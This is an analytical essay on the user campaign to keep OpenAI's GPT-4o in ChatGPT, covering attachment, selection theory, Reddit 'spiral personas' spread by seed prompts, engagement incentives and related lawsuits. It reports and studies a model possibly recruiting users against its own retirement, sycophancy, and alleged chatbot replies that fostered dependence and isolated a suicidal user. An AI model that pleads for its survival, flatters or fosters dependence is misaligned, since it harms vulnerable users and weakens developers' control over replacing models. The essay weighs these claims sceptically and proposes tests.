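*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgment about lost capabilities. It bases this reading on earlier research about people who had lost AI companions. Grief was certainly part of the protest, but the campaigners also gave reasons that don't depend on it.

Accessibility is a prominent concern for the campaigners. Some autistic and otherwise neurodivergent people used GPT-4o to organize their thoughts or prepare for conversations. The campaigners call the model a "cognitive bridge" and say it helped people take part in human relationships instead of replacing them. In their survey of 604 people, 79 percent of those who used GPT-4o for accessibility said rerouting had made it harder or impossible to use. Of the same group, 47 percent said their therapist viewed their use of the model positively,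 and none reported a negative view.

The survey shows that some people found the model valuable, but it can't show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed its users. Supporters of the campaign ran it, and someone who had stopped using the model after a bad experience would have had little reason to take part. The complaint about rerouting is more specific, since a person who relies on a predictable way of communicating can lose that support when the app switches models mid-conversation, even if the new model is safer on average. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought some neurodivergent or socially isolated people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also warned that very attached users might grieve as they would for a close friend.

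Other supporters had used GPT-4o for creative or academic work. The campaigners collected more than 1,070 testimonials, including one from a doctoral candidate who credited the model with much of the work behind a successful thesis defense. OpenAI acknowledged the creative uses in its January 2026 announcement.

Many people valued GPT-4o's companionship. Small mentions a woman who told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. The campaigners resent the suggestion that such users are ill, and they point out that OpenAI encouraged people to see GPT-4o as a companion. On the day of its launch in May 2024, when OpenAI showed it laughing and chatting by voice, Altman posted "her," the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. They also say that OpenAI employees mocked distressed users, and cite an invitation one employee posted to a "4o Funeral Celebration"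 on the day of the retirement.

The objections about consent and notice don't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone. People had paid for a plan that let them choose a model, and OpenAI sometimes replaced their choice without telling them at the time. It promised ample notice but gave them 15 days, while developers had three months to replace the API's chat version. When OpenAI said in October that it had "no plans" to retire GPT-4o, it wasn't promising to keep the model forever, but subscribers had reason to expect more than two weeks' warning. The campaigners also claim, without direct evidence, that OpenAI was already planning the retirement in October and misled people so that they would keep their subscriptions over the holidays.

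### What remained of GPT-4o

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities and their support for creative work. The company also added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and styles such as Friendly. OpenAI made these changes deliberately because users had asked for them, so people who wanted GPT-4o's manner influenced ChatGPT even though they couldn't keep the model.

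It is less clear how much the new models resembled GPT-4o. The campaigners thought GPT-5.1 was colder and more controlling, and found GPT-5.2's kindness insincere. But someone who misses a particular companion may reject even a close imitation, so the campaigners' reactions don't prove that the new models lacked GPT-4o's warmth. A fairer test would have people compare the models' replies to the same messages without knowing which model wrote each reply.

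A warmth setting may also affect fewer people than a warm default, because only users who want the warmth need to turn it on. Neither of the two influenced models lasted as long as GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after launching it.

In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were trying to preserve GPT-4o themselves by using the API to set up their own versions and using GPT-4o to train them. An app that sends messages to GPT-4o through the API stops working when OpenAI closes the version it uses. A separate model trained on GPT-4o's replies could outlast the original, but it would be an imitation, and there is no published evidence of how good these imitations were.

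The versions available through the API also may not have been the ones people missed most. OpenAI shut down the chat version four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and the remaining general-purpose versions dated from 2024, before the early 2025 updates that made ChatGPT more like a friend. Customizing these versions won't keep them available, since OpenAI shuts down customized versions on the same date as the model they are based on.

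BlueBeba was still using GPT-4o in October 2026, for a live session in which the model answered questions about video. These attempts suggest that users came to see moving a companion elsewhere as more feasible than it had seemed in the first days. Lai had found few posts about moving to another service, which she explained using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit*, leaving an organization, and *voice*, trying to change it from within. People who believed their companion existed only in OpenAI's model had nowhere to take it, so they protested. But her study covered nine days when OpenAI could still reverse its decision, and did. Once the company had announced a final date, leaving with a copy became more attractive.

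### The Replika precedent

Users of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly in 2023, when its company removed erotic role-play. A study that Lai discusses found that users felt betrayed and experienced the change as their companion's death, even though the app and its characters remained. ChatGPT users also kept the app and their old conversations after the switch to GPT-5, but many felt they had lost someone.

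Replika's main product was companionship, while most people used ChatGPT for other things. A general-purpose assistant can therefore provoke the same kind of grief, at least among some users. Naito contrasts both cases with the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when people complained mainly about accuracy and cost. The comparison covers only four cases, but it suggests that people object differently when they see a system as a companion rather than a tool.

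### What did the protests achieve?

Subscribers could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI removed the model twice, 190 days apart. The protests almost certainly caused the delay, because OpenAI had already removed the model when users protested.

Attachment was only one reason OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. People also complained about broken workflows and the loss of choice, and OpenAI restored several other older models too. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, though neither had a comparable following. So after OpenAI reversed its decision, users' devotion to GPT-4o doesn't seem to have kept it available any longer than those models.

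Users' attachment does not seem to have protected GPT-4o in the API, where its versions were not scheduled to last unusually long. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version for shutdown after 29 months, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown on the same day, after 40 months. The last two versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on the same day as GPT-4.1. Retiring a model can also cause problems for people who depend on it without being attached to it. Developers objected to losing other models as well, and one wrote on OpenAI's forum that the end of an image model might ruin the visual identity of a game.

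The February campaign to keep GPT-4o was better organized than the one in August, with more than 20,000 signatures and a planned cancellation strike, but it failed. In August, OpenAI had switched hundreds of millions of people to an unfamiliar model overnight, and many of the complaints were about GPT-5 itself. By February most people had moved on, and those who still chose GPT-4o were probably the ones who cared about it most. OpenAI also had newer models with adjustable warmth to offer, and stronger safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. It hasn't published how many people cancelled their subscriptions, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue it lost.

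## Can a system entrench itself without having goals?

Protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had intended. People protested partly because they loved the model's warmth, so in one sense the model's behavior delayed its removal. Living things also protect and spread themselves all the time without planning to. Philosophers of biology have tried to say when such an effect is a trait's function and when it is only a lucky accident.

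### Functions without a purpose in mind

A newly hatched common cuckoo, still blind and naked, pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest, and the parents then feed only the cuckoo. The chick doesn't know why it does this. Cuckoos behave this way because chicks that got rid of their rivals ate more and left more descendants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such a reason a *free-floating rationale*, a good reason that nobody had in mind when the behavior evolved.

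Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't why animals have them.

In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that this test counts too many effects as functions. He imagined a scientist who notices a break in a gas hose, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's test, releasing gas is the break's function, which seems absurd.

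Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) avoid this result by requiring a history of copying. A trait's *selected-effect function* is whatever earlier copies of the trait did that led to more copies. Cuckoos inherited egg-pushing from ancestors that benefited from it, but the broken hose has no ancestors.

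GPT-4o's return in August 2025 looks a lot like the broken hose. The model's effect on people stopped OpenAI from removing it, but no line of earlier models had survived for the same reason and passed the trait on. On Millikan's and Neander's accounts, then, preventing retirement was not a function of GPT-4o's appeal, even though the appeal helped delay it.

Justin Garson has proposed a looser theory, in which a trait can get a function by making its bearer last longer than others in a population, even if nothing copies it. GPT-4o doesn't clearly qualify here either, because OpenAI also restored other old models in August and retired two of them on the same day as GPT-4o.

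### Warmth and resistance to retirement

Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) explains a related distinction with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes fall through progressively smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through.

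If users gave higher ratings to warm replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those ratings, then there was selection for warmth. The distress people felt at losing the model would have come along with that warmth without helping to get the model trained or released. The order of events supports this, because OpenAI trained the versions that people defended before it first tried to remove one, so no retirement decision could have shaped them.

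Selection for resistance to retirement itself would require many retirement decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users would fight to keep 20 percent of a company's models. In each round of retirements, 60 percent of the defended models and 30 percent of the others survive. If the company builds its next models from the survivors, the defended share rises to 33 percent after one round, 50 percent after two and 67 percent after three. If new models inherit nothing from the survivors, the share returns to 20 percent each time.

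Even a rising share wouldn't show that the defenders were the cause, because defended models might also have more users, and executives might keep them for that reason alone. A researcher would have to compare models with similar use, cost and safety records, only some of which had devoted defenders. The researcher would need about 42 retirement decisions for models with defenders and 42 for models without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 60 versus 30 percent. GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT provides two decisions about one model, and the second was to retire it.

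OpenAI said it had carried some of GPT-4o's warmth over to later models, and it cited this improvement as a reason when it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

### Four readings of the GPT-4o campaign

Adele Lopez, who studied the Reddit accounts of people deeply involved with chatbots, comes closest to saying that GPT-4o recruited its own defenders. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), she credits the model with having "inspired a successful campaign" for its return. She first thought the model had found this tactic by luck, but later became less sure. She offers no evidence that GPT-4o planned the campaign.

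A chatbot could help a campaign to keep it in use. Someone upset about losing GPT-4o might ask it what to do, and it could suggest arguments and draft a letter to OpenAI. But a model trained to please people would help with almost any cause, including a dispute over a parking fine. GPT-4o's conversations were separate, but they all used the same model, so the same tendency could appear in all of them without any communication.

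Researchers could test whether GPT-4o favors itself by asking it to write one petition to save itself, one to save GPT-4.1 and one to retire GPT-4o. If the petitions were equally persuasive, ordinary helpfulness would be enough to explain its part in the campaign. If it argued better for itself, or kept bringing up its retirement with users who hadn't mentioned it, that would make it more plausible that the model was recruiting users to defend it. It still wouldn't prove that the model had a goal, because the model could be imitating the many machines in human writing that plead for their lives. OpenAI's records of conversations from August 2025 would be better evidence, because the versions still in the API are older than the ones people defended most.

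The second reading is that feedback entrenched GPT-4o without any such goal. This explains why a general-purpose assistant became so lovable and why that caused trouble for OpenAI. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He wrote that OpenAI had been following this attachment for about a year, yet the company still removed GPT-4o without warning.

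Feedback may be only part of the cause. OpenAI said it intended the April 2025 update to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective." Critics accuse OpenAI of deliberately tuning the model for engagement, which the company denies, according to Gizmodo. But even a company that wanted to maximize engagement would presumably want to be free to replace its models, so the resistance to retirement would still be unintended.

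Many campaigners prefer a third explanation, that they acted politically and for their own reasons. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, an analysis by supporters of the campaign, sorts 41,085 posts by their main theme. The company's power over models and when to retire them was the main theme in 44 percent of posts, and the model's value or what it was like to use was the main theme in 38 percent. Yet the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o, given in 4,951 posts, was a trusted relationship with it.

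Those 4,951 posts were 36 percent of the ones that gave a reason, so only about 14,000 posts gave one. We therefore can't tell from most posts about corporate power whether the writer was also attached to GPT-4o. Someone who has lost a companion has good reason to demand a say in such decisions, just as bereaved parents often campaign for safer roads. The supporters chose the categories and have an interest in showing that the movement was about more than grief, which is reason for some caution about the 44 percent.

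The last reading is that OpenAI discontinued a popular product. Willison quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and found that GPT-5 disrupted all three. Altman's apology was mostly about this kind of loss. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

| What happened | GPT-4o recruited defenders | Feedback entrenched it | Users had political reasons | A popular product ended |
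|---|---|---|---|---|
| People grieved for a particular companion | Possible | Explains it well | Doesn't explain it | Explains part of it |
| Campaigners objected to rerouting and short notice | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it well | Explains part of it |
| Subscribers wanted time to move their work | Doesn't explain it | Explains part of it | Explains part of it | Explains it well |
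| OpenAI restored other old models too | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Explains it, if people wanted a choice | Explains it well |

The last three readings are compatible. Feedback may have helped make GPT-4o appealing, people then came to depend on it for work or company, and when OpenAI took it away they objected as customers and as campaigners. Even if feedback entrenched the model, its users had their own reasons for objecting, some of them good.

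Only the first reading conflicts with the others, and only if it means that GPT-4o pursued its own survival. A weaker version, in which the model helped people who had already decided to defend it, is compatible with all of them. The success of the August campaign, which the first reading was supposed to explain, can be explained without a scheming model.

### Isn't this true of every successful product?

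Customers sometimes fight to keep a product even though it has no goals of its own. When Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe in April 1985, customers protested, and the old drink was back in shops by July. When the television network ABC cancelled two long-running soap operas in 2011, viewers protested and the vacuum-cleaner maker Hoover pulled its advertising, but ABC took both shows off the air anyway. Similarly, users protested both of OpenAI's attempts to remove GPT-4o, and the company reversed the first but not the second. Cigarettes have no goals either, and they have kept millions of customers who say they would rather quit.

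The objection is largely right. Every one of these products became harder to withdraw because people had used it, so each was entrenched to some degree. The explanation isn't wrong just because it also covers cigarettes, but that does make GPT-4o's survival weak evidence of anything new about AI. A larger claim has to rest on something chatbots can do that cigarettes can't.

A chatbot can discuss a person's reasons for leaving, answer each doubt as it comes up, and help a worried user write to the company. A soap opera can make its characters lovable, but it shows every viewer the same scene and cannot reply to someone who is thinking of switching off. The chatbot's influence has limits, since pleading put people off the app in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with goodbyes.

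Adaptation also makes a chatbot harder to replace because its users would miss different things. Everyone who missed the old Coca-Cola missed the same drink, so the company could satisfy them all with one recipe. A person who has spent a year with a chatbot may miss jokes, routines and a shared history that no successor has, and these differ from person to person. It is uncertain how much this matters, since memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

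The third difference is that a chatbot can talk about its own replacement. If a user asks whether retirement will hurt, the chatbot might say that retirement is like dying, that it is a routine upgrade, or that the model doesn't know. The answer could plausibly affect whether the user accepts the change or signs a petition. A plea against cancellation appears in a soap opera because a writer decided to include it, but a chatbot might make such a plea without anyone having decided that it should, because of old science fiction in its training data or because users liked that sort of answer.

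A developer could measure this before an ordinary retirement by randomly varying whether the chatbot discusses the change in a neutral, sorrowful or encouraging way, then counting complaints and cancellations. The sorrowful version would be hard to justify with vulnerable users. If the three groups behaved alike, the chatbot's way of discussing the change would have made little difference, and chatbots would be closer to soap operas than they seem. A developer could also use the encouraging version for everyone, an option tobacco companies don't have with cigarettes.

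### Do chatbot personas spread through their users?

A retired model might leave behind a persona, the character that a chatbot plays in a conversation. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and describes a pattern that began early in 2025. A user would report that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened". The user would then introduce the persona on Reddit, and within weeks nearly everything on the account would be about AI, much of it written by the chatbot. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because they keep returning to spirals, recursion and their self-awareness.

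The personas and their users produced two kinds of text that could reproduce a persona. *Seeds* are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. *Spores* are longer records meant to restore one particular persona, sometimes on a different company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a persona of the right general kind about half the time.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next months and a surge at the start of April. That timing fits OpenAI's 27 March update better than the memory feature it released on 10 April or the more famous update later that month. The most common risk factors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to be a risk factor.

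Her evidence is one person's reading of public posts. She did not count how many accounts fit the pattern and how many didn't, or compare them with a random sample of ChatGPT users, so her risk factors are impressions. Reddit posts also leave out people who had a similar experience and told nobody, and users who tried a seed, found it boring and moved on.

Lopez considers whether the personas are something like friends in need, whether they are parasites, and whether they are deliberately working toward a takeover. She thinks the most likely explanation is a mostly unplanned form of parasitism, in which a set of ideas happens to make people repeat it and many of those people end up worse off. She also thinks most of the personas are not malicious. Some cases looked harmless to her, and she says the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

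A commenter on Lopez's post objected that she had left out what the users believed. The commenter argued that if people think they have met a conscious being in trouble, it is natural to help it by posting its messages. They may be mistaken, but the commenter considered this misguided altruism, not parasitism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that this is a useful way to study religions, because a persona that claims to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true.

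The objection is strong, because predicting which personas will spread requires knowing why people pass them on, and that depends on what people believe and feel. Lopez replied that the host's consent doesn't matter, since an ant with a parasitic fungus might be delighted to spread it. That is a fair point about the word "parasite", but it doesn't help predict what users will do next.

A more basic doubt is whether the personas inherit anything, since Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents. One commenter suggested that seeds may work like prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion carries little information because those proteins could already take that shape. Likewise, GPT-4o may already have been able to produce a mystical character, and a seed may only have triggered it.

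Researchers could easily test whether seeds pass on a persona's traits. They could take seeds from ten different personas, use each in fresh conversations with several models, and ask judges to match each new persona to its source. If the judges did no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, seeds would be triggers, and there would be hardly any inheritance for selection to work on. Another commenter offers weak evidence for inheritance, reporting that a short text they had made restored the same persona on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to drift away from it. But the same person wrote the text and judged the results, and had spent months in what the comment describes as an altered mental state.

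*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay that builds on Lopez's post, argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely want peace and friendship while the pattern behind it spreads at people's expense, perhaps even because the persona is so likable. If this is right, a persona's sincerity tells us little about whether it is safe, and asking what it wants is the wrong way to find out why it is so common.

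The essay also predicts that patterns that depend on one long relationship with a user should become fairly mild, because a user in a psychiatric hospital can't keep chatting. Patterns that spread by getting people to post can do more harm and still spread. Those that spread through the training data of later models can do the most, since the user only has to upload the text once. Distinct strains should appear, each suited to its route. According to the essay, if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. That evidence would be weaker if the number of users stayed small, because few generations may have passed by then.

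One of Lopez's own observations favors the simpler explanation. Activity declined noticeably after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, although people could have moved their personas to other models. If the text could spread well by itself, losing one model should have mattered less. The removal may not explain the whole decline, however, because some users had already been losing interest, often after the chatbot told an obvious lie.

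Lopez also worries that later models will learn from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Posts about the campaign are likely to enter training data, and even if it succeeded by accident, a future model could learn that such campaigns work. A model that used this knowledge to protect itself would be acting on a plan, so the goal-free explanation would no longer apply to it.

### From one model to large-scale claims

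Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and militaries will favor AI systems that gain power and spread at people's expense. He calls such systems selfish in the biological sense, which doesn't require bad intentions. GPT-4o supports one premise of this argument, that selection by a company and its customers can produce traits nobody asked for. It supports the conclusion much less, because there is no evidence that the model gained power, its resistance to retirement was not why it was selected, and its developer eventually removed it.

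Selection could also favor AI that helps people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model families of AI systems that share weights and computers and can therefore all fail at once. Some members spend part of their resources helping humans, and others put everything into making copies of themselves. In normal times, helping is a disadvantage because it leaves fewer resources for copying. But after a shared failure, humans may prefer to restore systems that helped them, so a family with some helpful members is more likely to recover. Lo and Zhao don't assume that the systems care about people or intend to cooperate.

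A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal period each selfish system leaves 2 copies and each helpful one leaves 1.6. One period in ten brings a failure, after which humans restore a share *a* of the helpful systems and a share *b* of the selfish ones. If a fraction *f* of the family is helpful, its long-run growth per period is

0.9 log(2 − 0.4*f*) + 0.1 log(*b* + (*a* − *b*)*f*).

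If humans restore 80 percent of the helpful systems (*a* = 0.8) and 10 percent of the selfish ones (*b* = 0.1), the family grows fastest when about 37 percent of its members are helpful. Helpful members increase growth only if *a* is more than 2.8 times *b*. If humans restored 60 percent of the helpful systems and 30 percent of the selfish ones, *a* would be only twice *b*, and the fastest-growing family would have no helpful members.

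GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was a restoration of roughly this kind, and it shows why it matters how accurately people choose. OpenAI restored the model because users liked it and depended on it, but whether it had been good for them is still disputed. If people rescue whatever pleases them, then pleasing systems, which are only sometimes the helpful ones, gain the advantage that Lo and Zhao's helpful systems were supposed to have.

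Lo and Zhao identify several ways that helping humans could stop being an advantage for AI systems. The systems may learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that humans can rescue only a few. People may also stop trying to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, because judging them takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. In the model's worst cases, AI keeps growing without human help and the human population dies out. None of this describes GPT-4o, which could not copy or restart itself and ran only as long as OpenAI paid for the computers. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that such complete dependence on people offers humans some protection.

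Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to large-scale scenarios such as gradual disempowerment. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He expects attachment to chatbots to turn some people into public advocates for AI, while others resist because they feel AI is taking away their freedom. The advocates might join workers and companies that depend on AI in an "AI-loyalist" bloc, opposed by an anti-AI movement.

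The GPT-4o campaign is a small example of attachment turning into advocacy, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would be more realistic if it included such campaigns. But the campaign doesn't fit neatly into either of Jedlička's camps. The same people defended one AI system and attacked the company that made it, so loyalty to a model doesn't imply loyalty to the AI industry. They also complained of lost freedom because OpenAI was taking a chatbot away.

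Jedlička doesn't say how likely his mechanisms are or how strong they would have to be, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. If resistance fails, a gradual scenario would stay roughly as it was. Public pressure can also keep a model in use. In August 2025 the public organized and made a powerful company change course, the kind of response he says such scenarios leave out, and got more time with a model that its developer had wanted to replace.

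## Which pressures work against the feedback loop?

Users' protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement, but other pressures might discourage companies from making chatbots that people become attached to. Customers may prefer a blunter chatbot, and courts and lawmakers can make it expensive to offer one that encourages attachment. These pressures compete with the rate at which users come back, which a company can check every day.

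### How users received a less flattering model

OpenAI sharply reduced sycophancy when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's safety, the average score on a sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on ChatGPT, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

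Outsiders also found GPT-5 safer, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and fitted its advice to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT group that had studied ChatGPT with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better. It still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots, the weakness most relevant to attachment.

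OpenAI's safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations after the release and estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Without the same estimate for GPT-4o, this figure can't show whether attachment had fallen.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting well with users and declared a "Code Orange." His message linked to the memo that set the target of increasing daily users by 5 percent.

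Small changes could meet such a target. If people use ChatGPT on three days a week on average, raising that to 3.15 would be enough, which is one extra day per person about every seven weeks. Faster answers might achieve that, and so might a slight increase in flattery that hardly anyone would notice.

The Code Orange message shows that the head of ChatGPT saw a commercial problem with the safer model, but not that the reduced flattery caused it. OpenAI had also removed the older models without warning, and competitors were improving.

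OpenAI had been stricter about attachment when less was at stake. In 2020, Replika was building its companions on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff argued about whether to allow it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, while it was trying to win over users who disliked GPT-5, OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT itself.

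### What does "healthy engagement" reward?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement." In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's release, the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The Code Orange target is consistent with this policy because it measures how many people return, not how long they stay.

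Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that return visits are a better goal than session length. But attachment can also bring people back, so the policy rules out only one of the measures that could favor attachment.

OpenAI also argues that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul." This is partly right, because subscribers pay the same however much they chat, while every answer costs the company money. In a made-up example where a subscription brings in $20 a month and each answer costs 1 cent, a subscriber who sends 500 messages a month earns the company $15, and one who sends 1,000 earns it $10.

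A flat fee discourages idle chatter but can still reward attachment, because extra chatting can be profitable if it stops people from cancelling. With 90 percent of subscribers renewing each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and brings in $150. If heavier use raised the renewal rate to 95 percent, the average subscriber would stay for twenty months and bring in $200, despite the extra cost. Heavier use would earn the company more per subscriber at any renewal rate above about 93.3 percent.

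Advertising changes this calculation. If each answer carried advertisements worth 2 cents, every additional message would earn the company a cent, whether or not it made anyone stay longer. OpenAI was already planning to introduce advertising in late 2025.

One measure in the August post works against long sessions. OpenAI began using a pop-up in ChatGPT to ask people who have been chatting for a while if it is a good time for a break. OpenAI could find out whether this helps by showing the pop-up to a random half of its users and comparing how long the two halves stay and how often they come back.

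### Do business customers want something different?

A company that pays for a coding assistant gains nothing when its programmers chat with it longer. Programmers' reactions led Cursor and GitHub to adopt models that made fewer suggestions. Work also seems to involve less risk, since conversations about software in the Claude data were much less likely to disempower the user than those about relationships.

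Developers depend on such customers to different degrees. Reuters reported in October 2025 that businesses brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. People used ChatGPT much more for personal purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that only 4.2 percent of messages from consumer accounts were about programming. Even fewer, 1.9 percent, were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were for games and role-play. Ordinary users mostly ask for practical help, which gives developers another reason to care about accuracy.

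If revenue from businesses strongly discouraged attachment, Anthropic's models should do especially well on tests of attachment. The results are mixed. Claude models were among the least likely to encourage friendship in Kran and colleagues' 2025 test, but Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules more often than GPT-6 Astra or Grok-4.7 in Huang and colleagues' 2026 test. This comparison covers only a few companies, which differ in many other ways.

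Business customers may also exert less pressure than they seem to. The manager who buys an assistant wants accurate work, but the employee who rates its answers may enjoy hearing that a weak report is excellent. A developer can also train a separate version for consumer chat, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Programmers' preference for fewer interruptions would then have little effect on the version that some people talk to every night.

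### What have the lawsuits established?

By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. Many concern GPT-4o. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven cases asked California's courts to handle them together with an eighth. In the documents attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent through

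- a memory that stored intimate details
- humanlike mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- pressure to continue conversations
- constant availability, which could replace human relationships.

The evidence that these features foster dependence is uneven. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment and personal topics increased reliance, but memory made little difference over a month. Even if a feature fosters dependence, a plaintiff has to prove that it contributed to a particular death or illness.

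OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while two plaintiffs opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, which by then covered twelve cases, and paused them until a trial judge could take over. Ten days later OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By June at least 18 cases were coordinated, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

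That article describes the case of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times, and that it criticized her partner and urged her to keep talking to it rather than to the people around her. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports another case, in which the mother of a Colorado man who died in November 2025 accuses OpenAI of designing the chatbot to foster "unhealthy dependencies." OpenAI called that death a "very tragic situation" and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. In October 2026 lawyers filed three more suits, which are summarized in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In one, over the death of a 15-year-old, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize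 engagement.

The rulings so far concern how cases may proceed, not whether a company designed a chatbot to make people dependent.

| Case | Allegation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases against OpenAI | The company designed ChatGPT to create dependency | One court will manage the cases together |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI, in federal court | ChatGPT fed delusions that led a man to kill his mother and himself | The case may continue alongside a state case over his mother's death |
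| Garcia against Character Technologies | A 14-year-old became intensely attached to a chatbot and died by suicide | The plaintiffs may treat the app as a "product" at this stage |

Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers the Soelberg ruling of April 2026, but the Garcia ruling may matter more for other cases. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that plaintiffs now try to focus the dispute on a defective product instead of what a chatbot wrote, which lets them challenge the product's default settings, safeguards and marketing. These challenges could extend to how a developer trained and chose the model, which is where user feedback has its effect.

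State governments have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and claims among other things that ChatGPT causes behavioral addiction, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. They want courts to order changes to the product and make OpenAI give up profits from young users who came to harm. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

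OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. A small share of teenagers could still use it very heavily. If 1 percent used it for four hours a day and the rest averaged 12.7 minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

Such cases can become expensive. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial about addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company deciding how to train its next chatbot would have to take a cost like that seriously, even though a settlement does not establish that the claims were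 true.

Liability mostly discourages the worst outcomes. A family may sue over a death, but hardly anyone would sue over spending too many evenings with a chatbot. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by detecting crises and alerting parents, without changing what makes its product hard to give up. Courts are also slow. A company can complete an A/B test in a week, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o before any court had decided whether it was defective. A judgment could still influence later models.

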